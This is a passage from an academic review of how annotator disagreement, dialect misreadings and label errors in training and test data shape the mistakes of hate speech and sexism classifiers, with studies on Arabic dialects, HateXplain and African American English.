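Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset, MuDAS, is the best test of how much disagreement remains when annotators know the dialect. They collected comments from 68 YouTube videos on subjects such as divorce, women's work and the hijab. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect (Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic) labelled it as sexist or not. Annotators had to be nationals of the dialect's country, born there and currently living there. An earlier trial that checked only residence had let in people whose labels differed sharply from everyone else's.

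The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments in the final dataset, and their kappa was 0.532. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a lower average kappa, 0.47, across languages for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral.

Carelessness can explain only part of the disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with obvious answers among the rest, and the annotators got 98.3% of them right on average. When 96 comments reappeared in later sessions, annotators gave the same answer 93.4% of the time.

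The repeated comments allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement is due to chance. If all three annotators had the same view of every comment and differed only by chance, each would label a given comment sexist with the same probability $p$. One annotator who labelled it twice would give different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$, and three annotators would split with probability $3p(1-p)$. The three should therefore split one and a half times as often as a single annotator changes answer, which is on about 10% of comments. They actually split on more than three times as many. The annotators may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were, and a misreading that someone makes every time would go unnoticed. Even so, much of the disagreement probably reflects different standards. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments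 sexist and another labelled 55%.

Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *ArMIS*, tried to link such differences to religious belief. Three annotators, who described themselves as a liberal woman, a moderate woman and a conservative man, labelled 964 Arabic tweets for misogyny. Their overall kappa was 0.525, and the lowest pairwise kappa was 0.444, between the liberal and the conservative. The researchers then asked 32 people about 11 controversial tweets and again found that judgements varied with belief but not significantly with gender.

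The two ArMIS experiments gave opposite results, however. In the original dataset, which had only one annotator with each belief, the conservative labelled 44% of tweets misogynistic and the liberal 32%. In the follow-up, which had three conservatives, all men, liberals chose "misogynistic" in 80% of their judgements and conservatives in 39%. These results are good evidence that people judge misogyny differently, but poor evidence about what liberals or conservatives tend to think.

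### Hard labels, soft labels and perspectivist training

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared three ways of training a classifier when annotators disagree. They used AraBERT and MARBERT, two encoder language models already trained on large amounts of Arabic text, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on labelled examples.

Suppose two annotators call a comment sexist and one does not. Hard-label training uses the majority label, so the model's target score is 1. Soft-label training uses the share of annotators who said "sexist", so the target is 2/3. Perspectivist training gives the model a separate output for each annotator, with targets of 1, 1 and 0. The outputs share one underlying model, and their predictions can later be combined by majority vote.

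Each method adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

$$L = -s\log \hat{s} - (1-s)\log(1-\hat{s})$$

Here $s$ is the target and $\hat{s}$ is the model's score. With a hard label of 1, the penalty keeps falling as the score approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though one annotator in three disagreed. With a soft label of 2/3, the penalty is lowest when the score is 2/3. A perspectivist model calculates the penalty separately for each annotator's output.

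The table gives the results for AraBERT on a test set combining all three dialects. Macro-F1 measures how well the model matched the majority label. The distance from the annotators' votes is $2|s-\hat{s}|$, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible score. The last two columns show how this distance changed compared with hard-label training.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Distance from votes | Change on split comments | Change on unanimous comments |
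|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | 0.771 | 0.476 | – | – |
| Soft-label | 0.776 | 0.453 | −0.214 | +0.078 |
| Perspectivist | 0.777 | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

Neither alternative clearly changed macro-F1 for either encoder in any of the dialects. Soft-label training brought AraBERT much closer to the annotators on comments that had split them, but moved it further away on the unanimous ones. This would happen if the model became less certain about everything. Perspectivist training had the smallest average distance from the annotators, but its gains were small and inconsistent. Almanea and Poesio had earlier also found little difference in accuracy on ArMIS. Their three methods scored between 76.9% and 78.0% on 145 test tweets, a gap of less than two tweets.

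The models were also poor at predicting which comments would split the annotators. Given one split and one unanimous comment, the best encoder ranked the split one as more uncertain 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and up to 60% for a simple method based on word frequencies. A platform could not rely on any of these models to pick out disputed posts for human review.

### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

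Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by giving it the annotators' definition of sexism and some labelled examples. The model had a macro-F1 of 0.799 on the combined test set of 1,347 comments, compared with 0.771 for AraBERT with hard labels. The difference was small, and whether it was statistically significant depended on how the researchers combined repeated runs.

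GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, while the encoders flagged only 78–80%. But it also flagged 18–23% of the comments that all three considered harmless, compared with 12–14% for the encoders. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator considered sexist.

One person sorted 245 of the errors by type of comment. GPT-5.6 Terra alone had wrongly flagged 89 of these comments. Of those, 35 gave religious advice or prescribed modesty, and 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law. One Egyptian comment told a "sister" that the hijab was an obligation for Muslim women. None of the three Egyptian annotators considered it sexist.

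The encoders alone missed 73 sexist comments. Of these, 21 contained a sexist generalisation within a longer comment, and another 20 prescribed gender roles or expressed benevolent sexism, such as the idea that women are jewels whom men must guard. One Egyptian comment, from someone claiming to be a pharmacist, said that spinsters and divorced women took most psychiatric medication. All three annotators considered it sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the encoders, with only about 1,500 training comments per dialect, may have relied on obvious words that such comments lack.

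If a platform removed whatever GPT-5.6 Terra flagged, people could lose posts about religion or family life that speakers of their own dialect find acceptable. If it used the encoders, women would face more comments that blame victims or tell wives to obey. Macro-F1 does not show which group the mistakes would harm. The numbers on a platform would also differ, because the researchers deliberately included a large share of comments likely to be sexist.

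Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes came from the wording of the rule, since a broader definition of sexism that did not mention women raised its false positives from about 206 to 238. Other mistakes may have been a matter of judgement. The model's labels matched those of the two stricter Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of comments, but those of the most lenient one on only 73%, so a different group of annotators could have produced a different error rate. Disagreement between annotators does not explain most of the mistakes about modesty, because all three had labelled 23 of those 35 comments not sexist.

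Four smaller models built for Arabic did worse than the encoders, flagging 27–52% of the comments that all three annotators considered harmless. Every large language model also did worst on Egyptian comments. These comments were the most dialectal on average and had the smallest share of annotator disagreements, but neither fact explained most of the gap. The models may be worse at interpreting Egyptian Arabic, or the Egyptian annotators may have applied an unusual threshold for harm. Testing this would require a second group of Egyptian annotators.

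### Hate speech or merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found similar problems in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 English posts. Three paid online workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. On a platform that bans hate speech but allows offensive posts, the choice between those two labels decides whether a post stays up.

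The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%). That is more than the third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, but not an overwhelming share.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used English encoder, in three ways and compared its predictions with the majority label. The last column shows the model's average confidence when it was wrong about a post that had divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive".

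| Training | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Soft-label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.65 |
| Separate output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.50 |

Soft labels brought no significant gain in accuracy, and separate outputs made the model worse on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training methods cannot repair the labels. They recommend replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a scale of harm, and recruiting annotators from the communities that posts target.

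Accuracy against the majority label is a harsh test of methods designed to preserve disagreement. When annotators split two to one, one of them picked at random would match the majority only two-thirds of the time. The per-annotator model also averaged its outputs for 106 people to make each prediction. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging can hide minority views even when the model has learned them. The results therefore show that separate outputs did not help predict the majority label, but not how well the model predicted individual annotators.

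The confidence figures are more useful because platforms often remove posts automatically when the score is high, and the hard-label model gave its wrong predictions much higher confidence scores.

Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether HateXplain's annotators had misread the posts. The annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs where one annotator chose "hate speech" and the other chose "offensive", the two shared more than half of all the words that either had highlighted. The researchers argue that people who point to the same words but choose different labels are applying different standards.

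Highlighting the same words is reasonable evidence that annotators were paying attention, but it does not rule out misunderstanding. A Moroccan and a Yemeni could both highlight *zamel* in the same post and still understand it differently. In a multidialectal language, annotators would also have to explain what they think the highlighted words mean.

### Many perspectives and one decision

Perspectivists argue that datasets should preserve disagreement. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes weak and strong versions of this view. Weak perspectivists may give some annotators more weight but still produce a single label. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgements and study how they vary.

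The best argument for keeping individual votes is that a majority of three is weak evidence of what a community thinks. If 40% of a community finds a comment sexist, three randomly chosen members will still produce a "sexist" majority about 35% of the time. The majority label hides how easily the result could have gone the other way. It can also erase the views of the people a post attacks if they are a minority among the annotators. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) applies perspectivism to personalised moderation and treats each label as a valid expression of one person's view.

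A platform still has to decide whether a post stays up, and the best argument for a single standard is that people can know what it is. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the belief that a dataset encodes. Under such guidelines, disagreement suggests that an annotator has misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear. Personal filters also don't protect people when the danger comes from others seeing a post, such as one that reveals an activist's address.

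Treating every label as valid is especially risky in a multidialectal language, since it preserves mistaken labels from annotators who misunderstood a post because of a false friend. Perspectivist models may also do least for the people they are meant to include. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on 46 English datasets and found that the methods were less accurate at predicting annotators who tended to disagree with others. Some of those annotators may have held minority views, but others may just have been careless, which would also make them hard to predict.

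A single standard can be unfair too, even when people apply it consistently. Detailed guidelines produced high agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers warn that guidelines may ignore minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them.

Companies could keep every annotator's label and reasons, correct misreadings and misapplied rules, and still make one decision on each post under a published policy. The policy could be, for example, to leave a post up when qualified annotators still disagree about it. Such a policy would be hard to apply to most new posts because they have no annotators' votes, and the models trained on MuDAS could not reliably predict which comments would divide people.

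## How wrong labels become a classifier's errors, and why tests miss them

A classifier learns to predict the labels in its training data, including the wrong ones. Scattered mistakes do little harm because correct labels on similar posts outweigh them. Misreadings of a dialect are more damaging because they follow a pattern, which the classifier learns. Tests often miss the resulting errors because the dialect makes up a small part of the test set, or because the test labels also come from annotators who misread the dialect in the same way.

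### How wrong labels move the cut-off

Suppose annotators label a share $a$ of benign posts hateful and a share $b$ of hateful posts benign. Let $p$ be the true probability that a certain kind of post is hateful, meaning the share of such posts that competent judges would call hateful. A post can get a hateful label in two ways. It can be hateful and correctly labelled, with probability $(1-b)p$, or benign and mislabelled, with probability $a(1-p)$. Adding the two gives the probability that a classifier learns from the labels:

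$$\tilde{p} = (1-b)p + a(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)p$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the post if $\tilde{p}$ is above 0.5. Solving for $p$ shows which posts those really are:

$$p > \frac{0.5-a}{1-a-b}$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that the best classifier one could train to match such labels has this cut-off. They assume that $a + b < 1$ and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the post is really hateful.

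| Benign posts labelled hateful ($a$) | Hateful posts labelled benign ($b$) | The classifier flags posts whose true probability of being hateful is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

If both error rates are 5%, the classifier makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. Its scores are less extreme (a post that is certainly benign scores 0.05 instead of 0), but they fall on the same side of the threshold.

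If annotators label 30% of benign posts hateful, the cut-off drops to about 0.31. A post with a 35% chance of being hateful should stay up, but its score is 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.53, so the classifier flags it. If annotators instead miss 30% of hateful posts, the cut-off rises to 0.69 and more abuse stays online. These rates are illustrative, not measured in any Arabic dialect.

A platform may use a higher threshold, such as 0.85, when it removes posts automatically. For $a$ = 0.30 and $b$ = 0.05, the same calculation then gives a cut-off of (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.65, which is also about 0.85. A 30% error rate would therefore matter little at this threshold if annotators were equally likely to mislabel any benign post, but they are more likely to mislabel those that contain false friends.

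### Errors that follow particular words

Suppose a third of the benign posts in a dialect contain a false friend, and annotators label 90% of those posts hateful but make no mistakes on the rest. Their average error rate on benign posts is still 30%. A classifier that learns this pattern will now score benign posts with a false friend at about 0.9, above the 0.85 threshold, and other benign posts at about 0. People who use those words will have their posts removed even under the cautious policy.

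Scattered and patterned errors also affect other kinds of classifier differently. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) shows that if wrong labels are spread evenly, the best classifier's decisions stay correct until the share of wrong labels passes $(c-1)/c$, where $c$ is the number of classes, or 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. When the errors are concentrated among items near the boundary between classes, accuracy can fall sharply even if few labels are wrong. Methods designed to cope with label noise also lost accuracy when the errors depended on an item's content.

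Collecting more labels from the same annotators does not reduce patterned errors. If they misread a false friend as hateful 90% of the time, the share of posts labelled hateful in a sample of 100 benign posts containing it will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. With 10,000 posts, it will typically be within 0.3 points. The larger sample predicts the annotators' labels more precisely, but the correct share is still 0%. More data does help with accidental errors, such as one tired annotator mislabelling the only example of a rare word.

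A developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could correct for them, but would need separate rates for each dialect and, if there are false friends, for particular words.

### One model for several dialects

Developers usually train one classifier on all the dialects in a dataset. If the classifier can tell the dialects apart by their wording, it will in effect learn a separate cut-off for each. The cut-off might be 0.50 for speakers of a well-labelled dialect and 0.31 for speakers of a badly labelled one, even though the platform sets a single threshold for everyone.

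If the classifier cannot tell the dialects apart, wrong labels in one can cause errors in another. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example with 100 items from group A, all correctly labelled, and 400 from group B. Half the items in each group are truly negative, but 70% of group B's negative items are labelled positive. Of the 250 negative items in total, 140 are therefore labelled positive. A classifier that could not tell the groups apart and predicted the more common label for these items would call all 250 positive. It would be wrong about every negative item in group A, even though all of them were labelled correctly.

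False friends can cause errors in a pooled model even when every label is right. Suppose a training set has 900 Moroccan posts that use *zamel* as a slur and 100 Yemeni posts about the singing, all correctly labelled. A classifier that relied on the word alone would score every post 0.9 and flag the Yemeni ones. Modern language models also use the surrounding words, so a longer post about a wedding performance might not be flagged, but a short comment gives them less context. The model needs more Yemeni examples or information about where the writer comes from. Better annotation would not fix the problem, because the labels are already correct.

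### Why voting does not remove a shared misreading

Keeping the majority label works well if the annotators' mistakes are unrelated. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of posts independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same post:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three annotators each mislabel 10% of posts and their errors are independent, majority voting cuts the error rate to 2.8%. But if all three mislabel the same 10% of posts because they misread the same false friend, the majority label is also wrong on 10%.

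Most groups of annotators probably fall in between. Suppose 4% of posts contain a false friend that each annotator misreads 90% of the time, and each annotator makes unrelated mistakes on about 6.7% of the other posts. Each annotator is still wrong about 10% of posts overall, but the majority of three is wrong about 5.1%. Adding annotators removes the unrelated mistakes but cannot bring the error rate below 4%, because a larger panel is even more likely to choose the wrong label on posts with the false friend.

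*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. As a panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared causes make each member more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a panel of $n$ is worth, where $\gamma$ is the correlation between votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

If the correlation between voters' mistakes is 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. In the false-friend example, the correlation is about 0.3, so even an unlimited number of annotators would be worth no more than about 3.4 independent ones.

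None of the Arabic annotation studies described earlier measured how often annotators make the same mistake, but there are figures for language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The comparison is a little unfair to voting by human annotators, because the vote combined the best model with weaker ones, and people may share mistakes less often than models with similar training data. Content moderation often uses only two labels, so any two annotators who mislabel a post choose the same wrong label.

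More sophisticated ways of combining labels can also fail. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It assumes that annotators err independently, so it counts two people making the same mistake as two separate pieces of evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three language models, two of them closely related, in which this assumption leads to the wrong label even when each model's true error rates are used. In Arabic annotation, if two Moroccans and one Yemeni label Yemeni posts, the method may rate the Yemeni as the least reliable for repeatedly disagreeing with the other two.

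### The case of African American English

The best-documented example of a dialect penalty concerns African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two datasets of tweets labelled by paid online workers. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in AAE. Tweets with higher estimates were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

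Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets from the same dataset. The last two columns show how often the classifier labeled tweets "offensive" or "abusive" when annotators had not given them that label. "White-aligned English" is the researchers' term for tweets that the program associated with white Americans.

| Training data | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, White-aligned English | Wrongly flagged, AAE | Wrongly flagged, White-aligned English |
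|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets, "offensive" | 94.3% | 87.5% | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets, "abusive" | 81.4% | 82.7% | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The gap persisted on other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifiers labelled AAE tweets offensive or abusive more than twice as often as White-aligned ones. In another collection, from users who had reported their own race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive. Sap and colleagues had no human labels for either collection, so they assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found that classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all flagged AAE as abusive more often than Standard American English.

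These comparisons do not prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller dataset's creators found tweets by searching for words and phrases from an online list of hate speech terms, so its AAE tweets were not typical of the dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a model could learn to associate AAE with abuse even from perfect annotations.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the labels. They asked separate groups of online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was prompted to consider its author's likely race. For AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was 42.5% when workers saw only the tweet, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race prompt. The text was the same each time, so part of the original rating came from what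 workers did not know or had not considered.

The experiment does not show that the lower ratings were correct, because no panel of AAE speakers supplied reference labels. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels.

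Prejudice is another possible cause. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist. The annotators' race made no difference to how they rated AAE. That possibility of prejudice limits how far the American evidence applies to Arabic, because an American may understand every word of an AAE tweet and still rate it harshly, whereas a Moroccan may not understand all of a Yemeni post.

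Newer studies find that the penalty persists, though they measure different things. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested programs that detect emotion. They collected human labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, and for tweets with many AAE features they used only labels from three African American annotators who spoke the dialect. Judged against these labels, a popular program called SpanEmo detected anger in 60% of AAE tweets that contained none, compared with 25% of such tweets in General American English. The programs and the annotators who did not speak AAE reacted more strongly to features involving profanity than the AAE speakers did.

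Dorn and colleagues' study is the most relevant to the thesis because the people who judged the AAE tweets spoke the dialect. The programs made mistakes like those of outsiders, as they would if they had learned from outsiders' labels, but the study did not trace the mistakes to the training data. The study also had only three judges, its tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and mistaking a joke for anger is not the same as removing the joke.

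*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. The researchers used software to translate test questions and answers into AAE, then checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores. On AAE texts written by people, however, nine models scored the AAE version significantly higher than its mainstream equivalent, and six scored the mainstream version higher. Awkward translation may therefore be partly responsible for the lower accuracy and scores. In an earlier check of one of the translation tools, students who spoke AAE rated its output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

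In a smaller benchmark, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the widely used model toxic-bert gave AAE text an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as that of Standard American English text. This ratio does not show how many posts would cross a removal threshold, because all the scores might be low.

Reclaimed slurs cause many of the errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review an earlier test in which four systems judged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs to be hateful, with accuracies between about 18% and 40%. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains many examples of friendly swearing but few of slurs used in solidarity. If so, missing examples are as much to blame as wrong labels. Newer systems also have this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an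 audit of language models used as moderators, found that their agreement with people about reclaimed slurs was close to chance and often below it.

None of these studies trained the same model once on AAE speakers' labels and once on outsiders' labels. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the penalty comes from annotation and how much from the choice of training examples or the model itself.

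### How a test hides errors in one dialect

An overall false positive rate can hide a serious problem in a small dialect. Suppose a dialect makes up 5% of the benign posts in a test set, and a classifier wrongly flags 30% of them but only 3% of the other benign posts. The overall rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.0435$$

or 4.35%. A developer who expected about 3% might put the difference down to chance or consider it acceptable. Yet speakers of the dialect are ten times as likely as others to have a harmless post flagged, and they bear about a third of all the false positives.

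Measuring accuracy separately for each dialect may not reveal the problem either. In the smaller dataset that Sap and colleagues used, the classifier was more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English, although it wrongly flagged AAE tweets five times as often. Annotators had labelled 77% of the tweets in that dataset offensive, and an even higher share of the AAE tweets. A classifier that called nearly every AAE tweet offensive would therefore usually match the labels. Only the false positive rate isolated errors on the few tweets labelled inoffensive.

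Measuring the false positive rate separately for each dialect would reveal the 30% rate in the example, but only if the test labels are right. Suppose the test set has 1,000 benign posts in the dialect, and the classifier flags 300 of them. Annotators who misread the same words labelled 280 of those 300 posts hateful. The test therefore counts only 720 of the 1,000 posts as benign, of which the classifier flagged 20. The recorded false positive rate is 2.8%, slightly better than the 3% for everyone else, and the other 280 mistakes count as correct detections.

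A better classifier would also score worse on this test. Suppose the test set has another 100 dialect posts that are hateful and correctly labelled. A classifier that flagged only those 100 would have made no mistakes. But 380 posts are labelled hateful, so the test would count the other 280 as misses. A developer comparing the two classifiers by score would choose the one that repeats the annotators' errors.

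Wrong labels can also make unequal treatment look equal. In another example by Wang and colleagues, all of group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. The classifier appears to find 50% of the positive items in each group. Measured against the correct labels, it finds 50% in group A and 67% in group B. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found a similar problem in American criminal justice, where researchers use arrests as a stand-in for offences (*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, 2020). Even a small racial bias in who gets arrested could cast doubt on a fairness test's conclusions.

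A system can also have a low false positive rate because it fails to detect anything. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in 11 languages, using pairs of hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but still performed close to chance on Arabic and on Hindi in Latin letters. They also found that if researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated.

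Tests can also exaggerate unfairness. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers compared matched sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, the gap fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 statements about Black people that GLM wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Similarly, a test of Arabic dialects with mostly arguments from one country and mostly greetings from another could show a gap even if the system handled both dialects equally well.

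### How many test labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. The estimates for the three text datasets are 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon reviews. The researchers trained a model on each dataset, used its predictions to find labels that were probably wrong, and asked five online workers to check each suspect item.

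These are minimum figures because the workers checked only the suspect items. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the estimate was about 6%. Experts then examined a sample of images that the model had not flagged and found that 16% were mislabelled, which raised the estimate for the whole test set to nearly 20%.

This way of finding errors is poorly suited to false friends. It relies on the model's prediction differing from the label, and a model trained on a consistent misreading will predict the same wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues also assume that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the item's true class, but a false friend causes mistakes only in posts that contain it.

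Northcutt and colleagues also examined whether the errors would lead developers to choose the wrong model. Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers, which is reassuring for anyone using a fairly clean test set. But the ranking almost reversed on the images whose labels had been wrong. On those images, the large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models seemed to have learned the annotators' habitual mistakes, though the researchers could not establish why.

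The effect of label errors depends on how common they are. In this comparison, 2.9% of the test images were originally mislabelled. If that share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A multidialectal test set could have an error rate below such a threshold overall but far above it for one dialect. The developer would then choose the best model for most users and the wrong one for speakers of that dialect. These results come from photographs and models that are now old, and they don't settle whether better labels matter more than a better model.

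There is less evidence about hate speech datasets. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, checked part of the test set of HateXplain, the English dataset whose annotators often split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Their model's prediction differed from the recorded label on 597 of 1,922 posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 labels and judged 335 problematic, or 17% of the whole test set. Some posts labelled "normal", for example, contained insults aimed at an identity group.

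The 17% is not a reliable error rate. It could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 1,325 posts where the model and the label agreed, and both could be wrong about some of them. It could also be too high, because the reviewers included cases where the line between "hate speech" and "offensive" was inconsistent. Eilertsen and colleagues accept that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements.

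They also report that the model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% once they removed the 335 posts. That increase is weak evidence that the model was right, because they removed only posts from the 597 it had apparently got wrong. Removing any 335 of those 597 posts would have raised accuracy to about 83%.

The estimate closest to a multidialectal setting is also the least rigorous. In *Multi-Stage Training for Abusive Comment Detection in Indic Languages*, Rastogi, Ramaneswaran and colleagues (2026) used 700,000 comments in more than 15 languages from the Indian app Moj. After reviewing their model's mistakes and finding, for instance, very toxic comments labelled harmless, they estimated that 9–10% of the training labels were wrong.

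To test the estimate, Rastogi and colleagues trained a new model only on the comments that an earlier model had got wrong. When they applied it to the dataset, it predicted the opposite label for 98% of comments. They took this as evidence of wrong labels, but the same thing would probably have happened if the labels were correct. The comments a model gets wrong are those whose labels go against the usual pattern, whether the labels are mistaken or the comments are difficult. A model trained only on them will tend to learn the pattern in reverse.

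Rastogi and colleagues then reversed the labels they suspected were wrong, which raised the model's F1 score to 97% on the training data but left it at 88–89% on the competition's test set. They concluded that the test set contained similar errors. But the same result could also occur if the test labels were correct and reversing the training labels had taught the model nothing useful. They do not give separate error rates for each language or dialect, so we cannot tell from their estimate whether speakers of some languages face more wrong labels than others.

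## Does label quality matter more than the choice of model?

Some researchers argue that better labels reduce moderation errors more than a better model does. The evidence supports this when annotators make the same mistakes repeatedly and the available models are of similar quality, but it does not support a general rule. None of the experiments that changed the labels used posts in Arabic dialects.

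### What the claim means

The claim is that, for a given task, changing the labels alters a classifier's errors more than changing its architecture, meaning the design of the program that learns from them. If $E(m, \ell)$ is the error rate of model $m$ after training on labels $\ell$, the claim can be written as

$$|E(m, \ell_1) - E(m, \ell_2)| > |E(m_1, \ell) - E(m_2, \ell)|$$

A proper test needs at least two models and two sets of labels for the same posts. Researchers would train each model on each set, then score the four trained models against labels they have good reason to trust.

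The answer depends on how much the labels and the model change. Replacing a word-counting program with a modern language model is a bigger change than swapping one language model for another of similar size. Correcting one label in three is a bigger change than correcting one in fifty.

The effect of correcting labels also depends on whether they are used for training or testing. Correcting training labels can change which posts a classifier flags, while correcting test labels changes only its score, which may lead a developer to choose a different model. Studies of label quality often don't separate these effects.

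### Where the claim came from

The claim goes back to *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018), which rebuilt hate speech detectors from four earlier papers and compared four architectures on four English datasets. Two looked for telltale strings of characters, and the other two were larger neural networks that processed words in sequence.

The researchers trained and tested every architecture on each dataset. They then took models trained on the original papers' data and tested them on the other datasets. The table shows the range of macro-F1 scores.

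| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 0.85–0.87 | 0.11–0.23 |
| Hateful tweets, as opposed to offensive or ordinary ones | 0.63–0.70 | 0.28–0.48 |
| Racist or sexist tweets | 0.78–0.83 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Hateful tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.79–0.85 | 0.24–0.51 |

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that "model architecture is less important than the type of data and labeling criteria". This claim covers more than label quality, because the datasets differed in many other ways. The Wikipedia comments were on average about four times as long as the tweets, and the two sets of annotators had answered different questions. A model trained to find racism and sexism would miss many personal attacks even if every label in both datasets were correct.

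The score of 0.11 could also occur with correct labels. About 12% of the Wikipedia comments were attacks, so a program that classified every comment as an attack would score about 0.1, while one that classified every comment as harmless would score 0.47. The lowest-scoring model was trained on tweets and probably flagged almost all of the Wikipedia comments, which are longer.

The similar scores within each dataset are weak evidence about label quality, because the researchers never changed the labels, and the scores would not have revealed a misreading shared by the training and test labels. Models with similar scores can also make different errors, and GPT-5.6 Terra and the Arabic encoders, which scored similarly, made opposite kinds of mistake about sexism. Architecture did make some difference on the hardest dataset, where one network scored 0.70 and the other three models scored 0.63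 or 0.64.

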